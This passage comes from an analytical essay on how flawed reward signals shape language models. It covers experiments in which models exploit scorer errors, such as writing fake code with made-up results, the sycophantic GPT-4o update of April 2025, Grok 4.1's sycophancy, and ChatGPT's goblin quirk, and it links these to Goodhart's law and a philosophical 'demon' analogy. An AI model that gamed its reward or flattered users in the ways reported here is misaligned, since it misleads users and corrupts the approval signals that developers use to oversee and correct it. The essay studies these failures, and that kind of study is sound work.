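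Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. The same was true of an error that rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. But when the program accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, the outcome depended on the word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and mostly reasoned correctly, but stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write what looked like computer code, followed by a made-up result. According to Gupta and Joshi, their accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct scoring.

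These results depended on how often the original model produced whatever triggered the program's error and how much extra reward it earned by doing so, rather than on the error rate before training. Egashira and colleagues found that a model could collapse even if the program rarely accepted wrong answers at the start, because the program accepted more of them as the model learned what triggered the error. When the program accepted results that were merely close to the right one, its rate of false acceptance rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Gupta and Joshi add that models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

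Researchers have also reported cases they hadn't planned. A language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase announcing some reasoning. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of such an opening. Errors of this kind do not always do harm. In one study, incomplete tests of computer code inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not affect accuracy on new problems.

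The scoring program in Egashira and colleagues' experiment has no tastes and nothing to gain, so it can't accept an answer for the wrong kind of reason. Yet its errors grew during training, much as a rater's errors would if the rater liked flattery.

### The GPT-4o update and later cases

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

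The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

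This fits the analysis of Shapira and colleagues fairly well. The raters had written the prompts themselves, and a new source of reward gave more weight to what they liked. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of past conversations, and reports no test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to go by the users' response. It was using approval to check a model it had trained partly on approval, so a feature that won undeserved approval in training was likely to win it in the check too.

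Later cases resemble this one only in part. After xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported a marked rise in sycophancy. The model's two versions scored 0.19 and 0.23 on xAI's own test, where lower is better, according to Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*. xAI trained the model for style and personality but used other AI models to judge the results, so user ratings may have played no part.

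The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose 175% with GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the rise to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the reward gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that the company checked. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions, and the mentions spread to responses that had never earned this reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also mentioned goblins often.

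### The trained model and the demon

A model trained to win approval, like the demon who punishes people unless they admire him, gives people a reason to approve that doesn't make what they are approving of any better. The more effective that reason is, the less their approval proves. If users approve of nearly every answer from a model at a pressure of 10, the compliments may explain it, just as the demon's threats would explain why everyone admired him.

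The model also differs from the demon in important ways. The demon wants admiration, but the model needn't want anything, since training just makes high-scoring answers more common. OpenAI evidently didn't set out to build a flatterer. The demon also makes his threat openly, whereas the tenant doesn't know that the compliment is there because compliments earned approval in the past. Finally, a frightened person may be unable to admire the demon, but the compliment does make the tenant like the answer. In this respect the model is more like a hypnotist whom the threatened person might visit to acquire the admiration.

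A statistician can reply that existing theory already covers the case. Goodhart's law says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and the work on heavy tails turns this into theorems. There is also a theory of *performative prediction*, which studies models that influence the data they are meant to predict. Ordinary learning looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on data from a fixed distribution $D$. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model, so the quantity to minimise is

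$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr].$$

The users whose error rate rose from 8.5% to 35% are a simple example, because the model's parameters determined how many flattering answers they saw. The field is well established, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites at least ten papers on it.

This reply seems largely right. The important thing missing from the theory of fixed label noise is whether the model can cause an error by what it writes, not whether anyone had a wrong-kind reason. The goblins and the word "python" spread even though nobody flattered or bribed a rater. Conversely, a bonus for every approval is a clear wrong-kind reason, but if raters respond by approving everything, every kind of answer gets the same reward and the model has nothing to exploit. A rater who approves out of kindness and one who shares the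 user's false belief have different reasons, but their approvals push the model in the same direction.

The comparison with the demon may still help developers anticipate errors. A developer who asks what could make people approve of a bad answer will probably think of compliments, a confident tone and agreement, and can test for them before release. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o but hadn't built such a test. But asking this question wouldn't have led anyone to check for goblins.

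Goodhart's law also presupposes a goal that the measure was supposed to track. This matters most if a model can change what people like. Lang and Forré use a formula in which an answer's worth depends on how much a particular person likes its features. Suppose months of praise raise the value the tenant places on a compliment from 1.2 to 2. The flattering answer's lead over the accurate one then grows from 0.4 to 1.2. By her new tastes, the flattering answer serves her better than before, although it still gives the wrong notice period.

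The statistician could rely on the tenant's tastes from before she used the chatbot, but he would need a reason to trust them over her later ones, since people's tastes sometimes improve, as when a reader learns to value answers that name their sources. Someone who holds the fitting-attitude account would say that the compliment has no more bearing on the answer's merit after months of praise than it had at the start, and a follower of Moore could agree. Neither could object to a change in taste merely because a chatbot caused it, since they would have to ask whether the tenant now likes what deserves to be liked.
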